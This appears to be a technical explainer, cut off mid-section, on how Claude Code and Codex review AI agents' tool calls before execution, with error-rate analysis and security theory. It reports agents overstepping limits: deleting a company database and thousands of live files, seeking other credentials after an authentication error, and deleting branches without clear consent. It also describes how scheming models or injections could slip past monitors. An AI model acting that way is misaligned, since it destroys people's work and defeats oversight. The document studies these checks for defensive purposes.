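# Checking AI agents' actions before they run: monitors, retries, handover and human approval

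## Checking an agent's action before it runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a command line, a file editor or a web client. The model only produces text. When it writes a tool call (one action with its arguments), the software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. A pre-execution check allows, blocks or changes a proposed tool call before the harness executes it.

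Anthropic and OpenAI both build such checks into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The evidence here on how well checks work comes from deployed systems, developers' own tests, incident accounts, and research on computer security, rare-event detection and human supervision. It excludes the separate literature of experiments on control protocols, the rules that determine what happens to each action proposed by a model that may be working against its operators.

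### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, a version-control system, and it can exist on a developer's machine, on a shared server, or on both. The agent first proposed a command to list the branches on the server. The harness ran it and returned the list. The agent then wrote a pattern to select some of the branches and issued a command to delete them. If the harness runs that command, the branches disappear from the server for everyone who uses it, and the agent gets back a line or two of text confirming the deletion.

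A pre-execution check reviews the proposed deletion before it reaches the server. Anthropic's would block this one because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The first and third reasons depend on what the user typed, so a reviewer that saw only the delete command would find a valid instruction sent with the user's own credentials.

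Checks can also go in other places. An operator can cut the agent's permissions before the task starts. A filter can scan what a tool returns before the model reads it, and Anthropic runs one that looks for planted instructions. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts its monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, where a tool call, a shell command and a script written by the agent all turn into the same file and network operations. Someone can also read the logs afterwards.

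### What the check gains, and what it has to do without

Reading logs after an agent has acted is easier than checking an action before it runs, because the reviewer has the whole trajectory (the full sequence of actions and results) and can take an afternoon over it. For some kinds of harm, finding out afterwards is enough. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "compromise recording" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, and gave the example of a commander who learns that the enemy has seen a tactical plan and can then draw up a different one. They also noted that computer systems rarely relied on it, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it.

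Deletions are harder to undo. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* relays the founder's account that the cloud provider's interface then wiped the backups too. A log of those nine seconds could have explained the loss but not prevented it.

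The value of a check before execution therefore depends on what people can undo, and an agent's permissions are a poor guide to that. As Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?*, permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can reverse a mistake made with it. Restoring what a command changed may also leave its later effects in place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a local file that someone restores after the software containing it has been released to the public, which does not undo the release. The paper's rule is that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it should have before it runs.

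The drawback of checking an action before it runs is that nobody has seen its outcome yet. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) relays a developer's account of asking Claude Code to rebuild a test folder. The clean-up removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only some 7,300 of them belonged to the test, and the other 48,218 were live work. The test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", directories that look normal but lead to another location on the disk, and the deletion followed them. A reviewer would have had to know about the junctions to see anything wrong with emptying a test folder.

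*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of checking commands from agents that use a command line. A monitor can tell little from the text of a command such as "run this Python script" about which files and networks the script will touch, but running it to find out may change the machine or leak data before the monitor can step in. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, holds any outgoing network requests, and makes the effects real only if a written policy permits them.

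Hempel and colleagues add that a monitor sometimes can't tell whether an action is safe when the agent takes it. Suppose an agent, while setting up a project, follows an online guide and installs a small script that Git will run before every commit. Both legitimate projects and attackers use such scripts, and the difference appears only when the script runs. A monitor that can only allow or deny has to choose at installation, so it risks blocking legitimate work or leaving a malicious script in place. Their system can hold the change on a staged copy while the agent continues, and decide later. It can't always wait, though. A request to another company's server can't be undone once sent, so if the agent needs the reply to continue, the system has to decide before sending it.

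The check also has to be quick, because the agent waits while it runs and a task may involve hundreds of steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announces the company's own check, says it may have a small effect on cost and latency. It also says that risky actions may still get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the check has too little information about the environment to recognise the risk.

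### Four responses, and two kinds of model

Operators have four main ways to handle a doubtful action. They can have a separate model review the proposal and rule on it. They can ask the same model to try again, either after telling it why the first attempt failed or by drawing several answers and comparing them, which researchers call resampling. They can hand the step over to a model they trust more. Or they can hold the action until a person approves it, though people who see many such requests tend to approve them with little scrutiny. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of them, according to company data in @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*.

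The third response depends on the distinction between trusted and untrusted models. A model is untrusted if its operators cannot rule out that it would cause harm deliberately, and it is usually the most capable one they have. A trusted model is one they judge unlikely to cause deliberate harm, often because it is less capable. An untrusted model may be well behaved, but its operators don't know that it is. Security engineers use "untrusted" more broadly. Hempel and colleagues apply it to everything except the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine, so it covers the agent's model even if no one suspects that model of anything.

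The best reviewers are likely to be among the more powerful models, which operators find hardest to trust. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that reviews actions in OpenAI's Codex, and reports that more powerful models did better in evaluations both at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

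### Why an agent might do something dangerous

Anthropic's account of its check gives four causes. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. One agent in the incident log hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for another credential that would work. The second is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, as when an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy. The deletion through the 614 junctions looks like one of these mistakes. The third is prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The fourth is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Harm that such a model causes deliberately and against its operators' wishes is called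 sabotage.

The categories overlap. Anthropic classifies the deleted branches as overeagerness but says they resulted from a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds as much like a mistake. The distinction hardly matters for the check, because the remedy is to block the action whatever caused it.

How easily testers can test the check depends on what causes the harmful action. Anthropic tuned its monitor to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. Testers can create injections themselves by writing hostile text and planting it where the agent will read it. Misaligned models are harder to test for because real examples are lacking. When auto mode was new, Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned behaviour in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it. Testers can instruct a model to misbehave, but its behaviour will then reflect their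 guess about what a misaligned model would do.

A model that is really scheming might also adapt to the check. Trębacz and colleagues explicitly warn against treating their reviewer as protection against scheming. A model that hides its intent may phrase a request so that it looks benign, or it may do harm inside the sandbox, the restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Their reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. An overeager agent has no reason to do either, so a reviewer's good score at catching overeager actions is poor evidence that it would catch scheming.

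### The reference monitor

Computer security faced the same gap between accident and malice half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's response to the US Air Force, which had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel thought commercial systems could not support this because their designers had assumed that any violation would be accidental and had built controls to contain errors. Those controls failed against a malicious user who could write programs. The panel also saw little value in hiring "tiger teams" to break in. Every team it knew of had succeeded, and it argued that a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

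What the panel proposed was a reference monitor: a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- it must be tamper-proof;
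- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The requirements are hardest to meet together, as Anderson showed with GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when acting on a user's behalf. So the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would answer that objection, but the mechanism would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

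Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second requirement into a general principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were wary even of reusing an earlier answer to save time, since the authority may have changed in between. They argued for keeping the mechanism small because someone has to inspect it line by line. Ordinary use doesn't reveal its holes, since ordinary users don't look for forbidden paths. They also wanted the mechanism to refuse by default, because users soon complain about a wrongful refusal, but a wrongful permission may go unnoticed for years.

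A monitor is any model or program that judges an agent's actions. A language-model monitor fails the size requirement because it has no short list of rules for anyone to inspect. Sistla and colleagues conclude that such monitors cannot give formal guarantees because they are probabilistic and open to prompt injection. A language-model monitor meets the tamper-proof requirement at best partly. An operator can keep its software out of the agent's reach, but its verdict depends on text that the agent or an attacker has partly written, and testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer into approving commands. The harness determines whether the monitor is always invoked. It could send the monitor every call, but in practice both companies exempt whole classes of action to save time and reduce interruptions.

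Agents need more than a classical reference monitor. Anderson's grid would have allowed the branch deletion, because the user had the right to delete branches on the server and the agent was acting with the user's rights. A list of permissions does not show whether the user wanted the deletion. Hempel and colleagues measured what happens when a system relies on written policy alone. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in an agent's tasks, a strict version of their monitor refused every action it could not approve from the policy, and the agent completed 42.7% of its legitimate tasks. When a language model decided the cases the policy left open, the agent completed 85.1%, and any change in the attack success rate was within the variation between runs. The system's guarantees do not depend on the language model, which can influence the monitor only in those open cases.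 This seems the right way to divide the work, though the result concerns injected instructions and does not carry over to a model that sabotages its task on its own initiative.

### Counting a check's errors

Nobody can prove a language-model monitor correct, so its users have to judge it by how often it errs. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a check stops, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and sample sizes that Anthropic published for its check, and they assume that everything in the company's sample of ordinary traffic was harmless.

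| | Blocked | Allowed to run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 43 (catch rate 83%) | 9 (miss rate 17%) | 52 |
| Harmless actions | 40 (false-alarm rate 0.4%) | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The false-alarm rate is more reliable than the miss rate. It is based on ten thousand harmless actions, which is enough for a good estimate, at least for the work that Anthropic's employees do. The miss rate is based on only 52 harmful actions, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

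In use, the share of alarms that are genuine depends on how rare harmful actions are among everything the agent does, which neither error rate measures. In the table, 43 of the 83 blocked actions were harmful, but that proportion doesn't predict the share in use, because Anthropic collected the harmful and harmless actions separately and the size of each group reflects what it could gather.

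## Deciding which actions need a check

Most of an agent's actions never reach a monitor. The harness first uses fixed rules to sort proposed tool calls into those that run immediately and those that go to a monitor or a person.

A harmful action that is wrongly exempted from checking will run, just as if the monitor had missed it. Suppose a monitor stops 83% of the harmful actions it checks, but 10% of harmful actions are exempted. The system then stops 0.9 × 83%, or about 75%, of harmful actions. Even a perfect monitor would stop only 90% with these exemptions.

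### Claude Code's three tiers

Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces the user's approval prompts with a monitor, sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first contains commands the user has chosen to always allow and tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code. The second contains edits to files inside the project directory. Everything else goes to the monitor: shell commands, web requests, calls to external services, file operations outside the project, and the launch of subagents (further agents that take on part of the task).

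Project edits skip the monitor because developers can inspect and reverse them through version control. But version control can't restore the old contents of a file that nobody committed, and some project files take effect without anyone looking at them, like the script from the previous section that Git runs before every commit. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists such files as "protected paths". They include Git's own folder, the command line's start-up files, and Claude Code's settings. In auto mode, a write to one of them goes to the monitor even if a user's rule would allow it.

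Reading changes nothing, but it can bring a password or a planted instruction into the text the agent works from. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files outside the project as well as inside it. The first time the agent tries to read one outside, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads. In background and non-interactive sessions, the read goes ahead without the question.

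### Codex's sandbox boundary

Codex sorts actions by whether they stay inside a sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the operating system confines every command the agent runs and any program the command starts. Actions within those limits run without review. When the agent needs to go beyond them, it requests approval from the user or, if the user has switched on Auto-review, from a separate reviewer model.

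According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox on a developer's machine has no network access and allows writes only in the workspace (the current folder and the temporary directories). The workspace's Git folder is read-only. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to the reviewer: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the writable folders, visits to a new website, and some calls to external tools. Whether a call to an external tool needs approval depends partly on the tool's labels. A tool labelled "destructive" always needs approval, so this protection depends on the developer labelling it correctly.

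The table compares the two products in a version-controlled project, with default sandbox settings and no rules added by the user.

| Proposed action | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | Runs at once | Runs at once |
| Edit a source file | Runs at once | Runs at once |
| Run a script that changes only project files | Goes to the monitor | Runs at once |
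| Delete project files with `rm -rf` | Goes to the monitor | Runs at once |
| Change a file in the Git folder | Goes to the monitor | Goes to the reviewer |
| Push commits to a server | Goes to the monitor | Goes to the reviewer |

Codex would let a script delete a morning's uncommitted work without review, because all the files are inside the workspace. Codex keeps the Git folder read-only, but that protects only committed work. Claude Code would send the same command to its monitor, which might miss the danger. But if a script tries to contact an outside server from inside Codex's default sandbox, it fails even if nobody understood what the script would do. Claude Code's monitor has to work out what the script would do from the text of the commands, unless the user has turned on the optional sandbox.

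The boundary also depends on the user's settings. If a user gives the sandbox unrestricted network access, an outgoing request no longer crosses the boundary, so it doesn't trigger a review. OpenAI recommends the automatic setting only for folders under version control, and read-only access for others. This is a crude way of sorting whole folders by how easily someone could undo the agent's work.

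### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests. Instead there were three interruptions, a 240-fold reduction, which is in line with the company's general figure of roughly 200. The sandbox exempted about 93% of the actions before any model reviewed them. The reviewer then approved 99% of the actions it received, so Codex blocked 0.07% of all actions.

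These figures measure convenience, not how many of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did damage inside the sandbox or how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox's configuration. An operator who enlarged the sandbox would move actions from the 720 to the 9,280, which would make the ratio look better without changing what the agent does.

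### Rules that users write

Users can add their own exemptions by writing allow-rules. An allow-rule names a command, or the beginning of one, that the harness should run without asking. People write these rules to avoid prompts, and they tend to make them broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. If those two shares refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows practically any command.

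A rule that allows an interpreter is broad because the harness matches the start of the command, while the effect depends on the program that follows. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with `python` allows a script that erases a disk as well as one that adds two numbers.

Many users went further and switched prompts off. In the same data, 62% of users had at least once either used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A better guide to daily habits is the share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, which was 25%. These data predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans.

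Trębacz and colleagues report the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with no sandbox or approvals.

Broad permission rules would undermine auto mode, because Claude Code applies a user's rules before it consults the monitor. If someone who had allowed all Python commands switched to auto mode, the monitor would never check the commands most capable of causing damage. Auto mode therefore suspends broad rules until the user leaves it. These include rules that allow all shell commands, any use of an interpreter, commands that run a package manager's scripts, or the launching of subagents. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force.

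Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete, and its documentation records one omission. Claude Code has a tool, confusingly named Monitor, that runs shell commands. Until version 2.1.236, a user's rule allowing that tool stayed in effect after the switch to auto mode, so its commands ran without review. Narrow rules can also let unreviewed code run, since a test command runs whatever code the project's tests contain, and the agent may edit that code without review.

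A better rule depends on the part of a command that determines its effect. OpenAI (2026) exempts `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs` for its own engineers, since these commands only inspect a computing cluster. Exempting every command that begins with `kubectl` would also exempt deletions. The company applies a similar rule to network access. The agent may contact domains on an allowed list, can't reach blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

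### The same command on a different target

This works for `kubectl get` because the command only reads, whatever its target. The safety of many other commands depends on the target. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, chose the job whose name looked closest, and tried to delete it. The command would have been correct for the user's job but destructive for a colleague's, and a rule based on how the command begins can't distinguish the two cases.

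The risk of other commands depends on the state of the machine. `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to the last commit, which does no harm if the developer has changed nothing since then but may otherwise discard a day's work. Claude Code now runs `git status` before such a command and gives the monitor the result. Anthropic points out that the same `git push` can be routine or a leak depending on its destination, so the harness checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

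Sometimes the text of a command doesn't show its target. `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything in the folder named by the variable DIR, and if the variable is empty, it deletes from the root of the file system. Anthropic treats this pattern as a removal of a critical path, which no allow-rule can approve. Its monitor also blocks, by default, a forced recursive delete whose target is a variable that is never assigned a value in the text the monitor receives. The agent can get past the block by working out the real path and writing it into the command, which gives the monitor a specific target to check.

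In all these cases, the need for a check depends on whether someone can reverse the action and how far its effects reach, especially whether they touch other people's work. Claude Code often uses who created something as a proxy for reach. The agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but the default rules block a command that selects jobs by label if it could catch other users' jobs. The agent may also amend a commit it made itself, as long as nobody has pushed it to a server, where others may already have copied it. These are sensible proxies, but they can fail, for example when a colleague has come to rely on a job the agent created earlier that day.

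Whether an action reaches outside also depends on which locations the monitor trusts. By default, Anthropic's monitor trusts only the working directory and the servers already configured for the repository. A company has to add its other repositories and storage to the trusted list, or the monitor will block actions such as writing to a team's cloud storage. A server address that the agent adds during the session isn't trusted, because otherwise the agent could extend the list by itself.

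Looking up these facts takes time, so some systems reuse earlier answers. Claude Code does this for network connections from its sandbox. Once the monitor has allowed a host, later connections to that host go through without a new check until new content enters the conversation. Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about remembered permissions applies here, and the expiry condition partly addresses it.

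### What a monitor can enforce

Better facts about a command help only if a monitor can enforce the policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor's decisions can depend on what has happened so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

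Schneider treats a run of the program as a sequence of steps. Write A(σ) for "run σ is acceptable", and τσ for a finite run τ followed by further steps σ. A policy that the monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

- The policy judges each run by itself. A program satisfies it exactly when A(σ) holds for every run σ that the program can produce.
- Later steps cannot redeem a bad beginning. If A(τ) is false, then A(τσ) is false for every σ.
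- A bad run goes bad at a definite step. If A(σ) is false, there is some number i for which the first i steps of σ are already unacceptable.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, a term much older than AI safety, meaning roughly that some particular bad thing never happens. Ordinary access control qualifies because the violation is the forbidden access itself. A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it can't enforce all of them. For example, a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent the violation because it can't stop time from passing.

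In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

Schneider notes that a monitor can safely skip a step that would leave its state unchanged, which is how memory-protection hardware keeps its overhead low. Under his example policy, "no sending after reading", the monitor can't skip file reads, because a read makes later messages forbidden. Claude Code exempts most reads from review and leaves read-only lookups out of the record its monitor receives. Its monitor therefore couldn't enforce that policy as written, and has to judge each message by whether the user authorised it. Codex's reviewer receives relevant earlier tool calls and their outputs,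 so it can take a read into account. Schneider also warns that a program that can corrupt the filter that skips steps can defeat the monitor behind it.

With routing, an action runs if an exemption covers it or the monitor approves it, so each new exemption can only let more actions through. By contrast, adding a second of Schneider's monitors to a program can only make the system stricter, because every step must then satisfy both.

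#### "Never send a secret outside"

Whether a monitor can enforce this rule depends on what the rule means. If it means "Never send this file to an address that is not on the list", a specific action would violate it, and a monitor that recognises the file and the address can block that action. "Nobody outside may learn anything about the secret" is what Schneider calls an information flow policy, and no single run can settle whether a program obeys it. For example, if an agent posts the words "build 7" on a public page, whether that reveals anything depends on what the agent would have posted if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only the run that took place.

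Operators can avoid this problem by enforcing a stricter rule that implies the one they want. "No sending after reading" is such a rule, and a sandbox that blocks all network traffic enforces another. But stricter rules also stop harmless work, and they miss any way of sending data that the operator hasn't listed. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send data, some of them buried deep inside it. The list gets long for a coding agent. Anthropic's default block rules, for example, cover links that carry the data in the address, and changes to automated build instructions that would send out a secret the next time the build runs.

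#### "The task is eventually finished"

This rule fails Schneider's conditions for another reason. An agent that hasn't finished might still finish at its next step, so an unfinished run has never definitely broken the rule. His example is a seller who takes a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

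In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker describe an "edit automaton", a monitor that can suppress or insert actions as well as stop the program. It can therefore hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had happened, then release them once the whole series is acceptable. They require that the monitor's output always obeys the policy, and that a run which already obeys it is left unchanged.

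With these powers, a monitor can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Under such a policy, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. Doing nothing must also be acceptable, and the monitor must be able to decide whether any finite run is. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some policies that a monitor cannot enforce if it can only stop the program. For example, a policy may require a program that does anything to eventually write an audit record. The run violates this policy until the program writes the record, so such a monitor would have to cut off runs that would later comply. An edit automaton instead holds back every action until the program writes the record.

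If "finished" means that the agent performs some recognisable last step, the same method works. As with a bank transfer, either every change takes effect or none does, and nobody outside sees half-finished work. The monitor still can't make the agent finish. If the last step never comes, it releases nothing, which satisfies the rule but doesn't help the user. If "finished" means only that the agent eventually stops running, even an edit automaton can't enforce it, because every finite beginning of an endless run looks like a run that could have stopped there. A monitor can enforce a limit on the number of steps, but this will cut off some tasks that were about to succeed.

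Edit automata don't solve the problem of secrets, since they too examine only one run at a time. They also depend on being able to simulate an action before it happens. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't do this with an email, because it can't simulate sending one, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then treat the email as never sent. The staged file changes that Hempel and colleagues use apply the same idea in practice and have the same limit.

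## Review by a separate model

When no exemption covers a proposed tool call, the harness holds the call and sends it to another model, the monitor, for review. The agent has to work out how to finish the task, but the monitor only has to decide whether this one action should run. Trębacz and colleagues give that difference as the reason for a separate model call. An agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval request as another obstacle, while a reviewer with no task to complete is not.

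Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review in April. In November, Google was offering a similar check, called semantic governance policies, as a preview for companies that run agents on its cloud. Anthropic has published the most about how its monitor works and how often it makes mistakes.

### From proposal to verdict

In another case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent wrote a command to share a script for debugging by publishing it as a GitHub Gist, a web page for code snippets. In auto mode, the harness would hold this command and send the monitor the user's messages, the agent's tool calls so far, the pending command, and a long set of instructions.

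Under the instructions, the monitor must first work out what the action would actually do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the monitor has to judge the script's contents. Several commands joined together count as one action. The Gist command would put the contents of a file on an outside website.

The monitor then compares that effect with a list of block rules, of which the March version had more than twenty. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust (such as code from an unknown repository), and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A short list of exceptions allows harmless actions that technically match a block rule, such as installing a package that the project already lists. Publishing the script as a Gist on an outside site matches the rules on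 leaks, and no exception covers it.

The monitor also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. The user might consider the script confidential, so the monitor should stop the agent from publishing it unless the user asked for that.

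Users can change the block rules, the exceptions and the list of trusted locations. The instructions for interpreting actions and consent are the same for everyone.

If the verdict is "allow", the harness runs the command. If it is "block", the agent receives a refusal in place of the command's output, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the refusal in most sessions names the rule that the action matched, without further explanation. If no verdict arrives, for example because the connection fails, Claude Code denies the action, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default.

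### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

A monitor that reasons at length before each verdict makes fewer false alarms, but it is slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore runs the review in two stages. In the fast stage, the monitor produces a single token (a word or part of one) that means "block" or "allow", and its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If the answer is "block", the monitor receives the same input again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before answering, and this second verdict decides whether the action runs. Because only the last instruction has changed, the system can reuse almost all the processing from the fast stage.

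Suppose the fast stage allows a share m₁ of harmful actions, and the reasoning stage releases a share m₂ of the harmful actions that the fast stage flagged. Let f₁ be the share of harmless actions that the fast stage flags, and f₂ the share of those that the reasoning stage still blocks. The error rates of the whole system are then:

- miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂
- false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

The reasoning stage can remove false alarms, but it cannot catch a harmful action that the fast stage allowed. Anthropic therefore tuned the fast stage to catch more than the reasoning stage does, and accepted that this would cause many false alarms.

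| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These figures imply that the reasoning stage released about 95% of the false alarms it received, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the fast stage had caught. So it separates harmless from harmful actions, though imperfectly, and it runs on fewer than one call in ten.

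A false-alarm rate of 0.4% is low for a single call, but false alarms add up over a session. At that rate, which Anthropic published, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included a denial. This may be evidence that the monitor is useful, as the article claims, but false alarms alone could also produce that figure.

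### How much the 52 cases can show

The leak test's result is fairly precise, with 57 misses in 1,000 cases and a standard 95% interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. The interval for the 52 overeager actions is much wider, about 9% to 30%, and a user would need quite different levels of caution at each end. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so Anthropic would need about 200 cases to halve it.

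The rise from 6.6% to 17% is also based on very few actions. The reasoning stage must have released five or six overeager actions that the fast stage had flagged. (The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, since three misses in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but an average over repeated runs would produce one like it.) The size of the rise is in doubt, but not its direction, because a stage that can only release actions can only add misses.

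Anthropic generated the leaks artificially. They include web requests that carry sensitive data, pushes to untrusted servers, and passwords embedded in web addresses. The commands are often written to hide what they do, but the monitor still caught the leaks more often than it caught the overeager actions, which nobody had tried to disguise.

All these numbers describe the March 2026 version of the monitor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since made Claude Sonnet 5 the default and changed the rules. For example, the monitor blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch in March, but now allows them by default. In August, Anthropic published a catch rate of 89% from an experiment designed to compare the monitor with human reviewers. That experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so its result doesn't update the 83% catch rate on the 52 real cases.

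### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger when the agent was about to delete something, change shared infrastructure, or force-push, which means overwriting the history on a server with the agent's own version. But it misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or a set of proposed changes to a project), and the monitor treated this as permission to force-push. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

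This helps explain why reasoning leads to more misses. More than half of the overeager actions that got through had been flagged by the fast stage and then released. A monitor that reasons about consent can find a remark in the conversation that looks like approval, and a long session usually contains one. The same tendency probably also explains the better results on leaks, since users rarely say anything that sounds like permission to send passwords to an unknown server.

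*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this weakness with 128 prompts for tasks in running software and servers. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which targets the user meant, how far the effects might spread or how risky the action was. The monitor judged 160 of the resulting actions. It missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

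With a miss rate of 70.3%, the monitor blocked 29.7% of the harmful actions, slightly less than the share of harmless actions it blocked. On these tasks, its verdict therefore gave practically no information about whether an action was harmful. A further 93 actions were edits to project files, which skip the monitor, and including them raises the system's miss rate to 81.0%. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they tested a fundamentally different workload. They made the prompts ambiguous on purpose, and a person who didn't know the intended answer might also have had to guess. But real users do write requests like "clean up old branches", so the result suggests that the monitor may miss many harmful actions when instructions are vague.

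Anthropic's documentation now says that a user's approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing permission. These rules address both kinds of mistake described above, but the monitor still has to apply them correctly.

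For data leaks, Anthropic has gone further and tried to make the monitor's decision independent of the user's consent. Sending code or secrets to an outside location is now in a category of actions that the monitor should never approve, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A monitor can also follow its rules and still let harm through. On the day of auto mode's release, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the default exceptions let an agent install every package a project lists. If the list doesn't fix the exact version of each package, the agent may install a release that an attacker has tampered with. That had happened to users of the LiteLLM package the same morning. Willison was unconvinced by AI-based protection against injected instructions because its results vary between runs, and said he would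 rather rely on a sandbox.

### OpenAI's reviewer

The reviewer in Codex is itself an agent. OpenAI gives it a shortened record of the conversation and the exact request, and it can look up missing facts with read-only commands, though it rarely does so. It returns a verdict with a written rationale. If it denies the request, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent. If the review times out, Codex tells the main agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

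A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which receives the user's approval as part of the record. The reviewer treats the approval as evidence and may refuse again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

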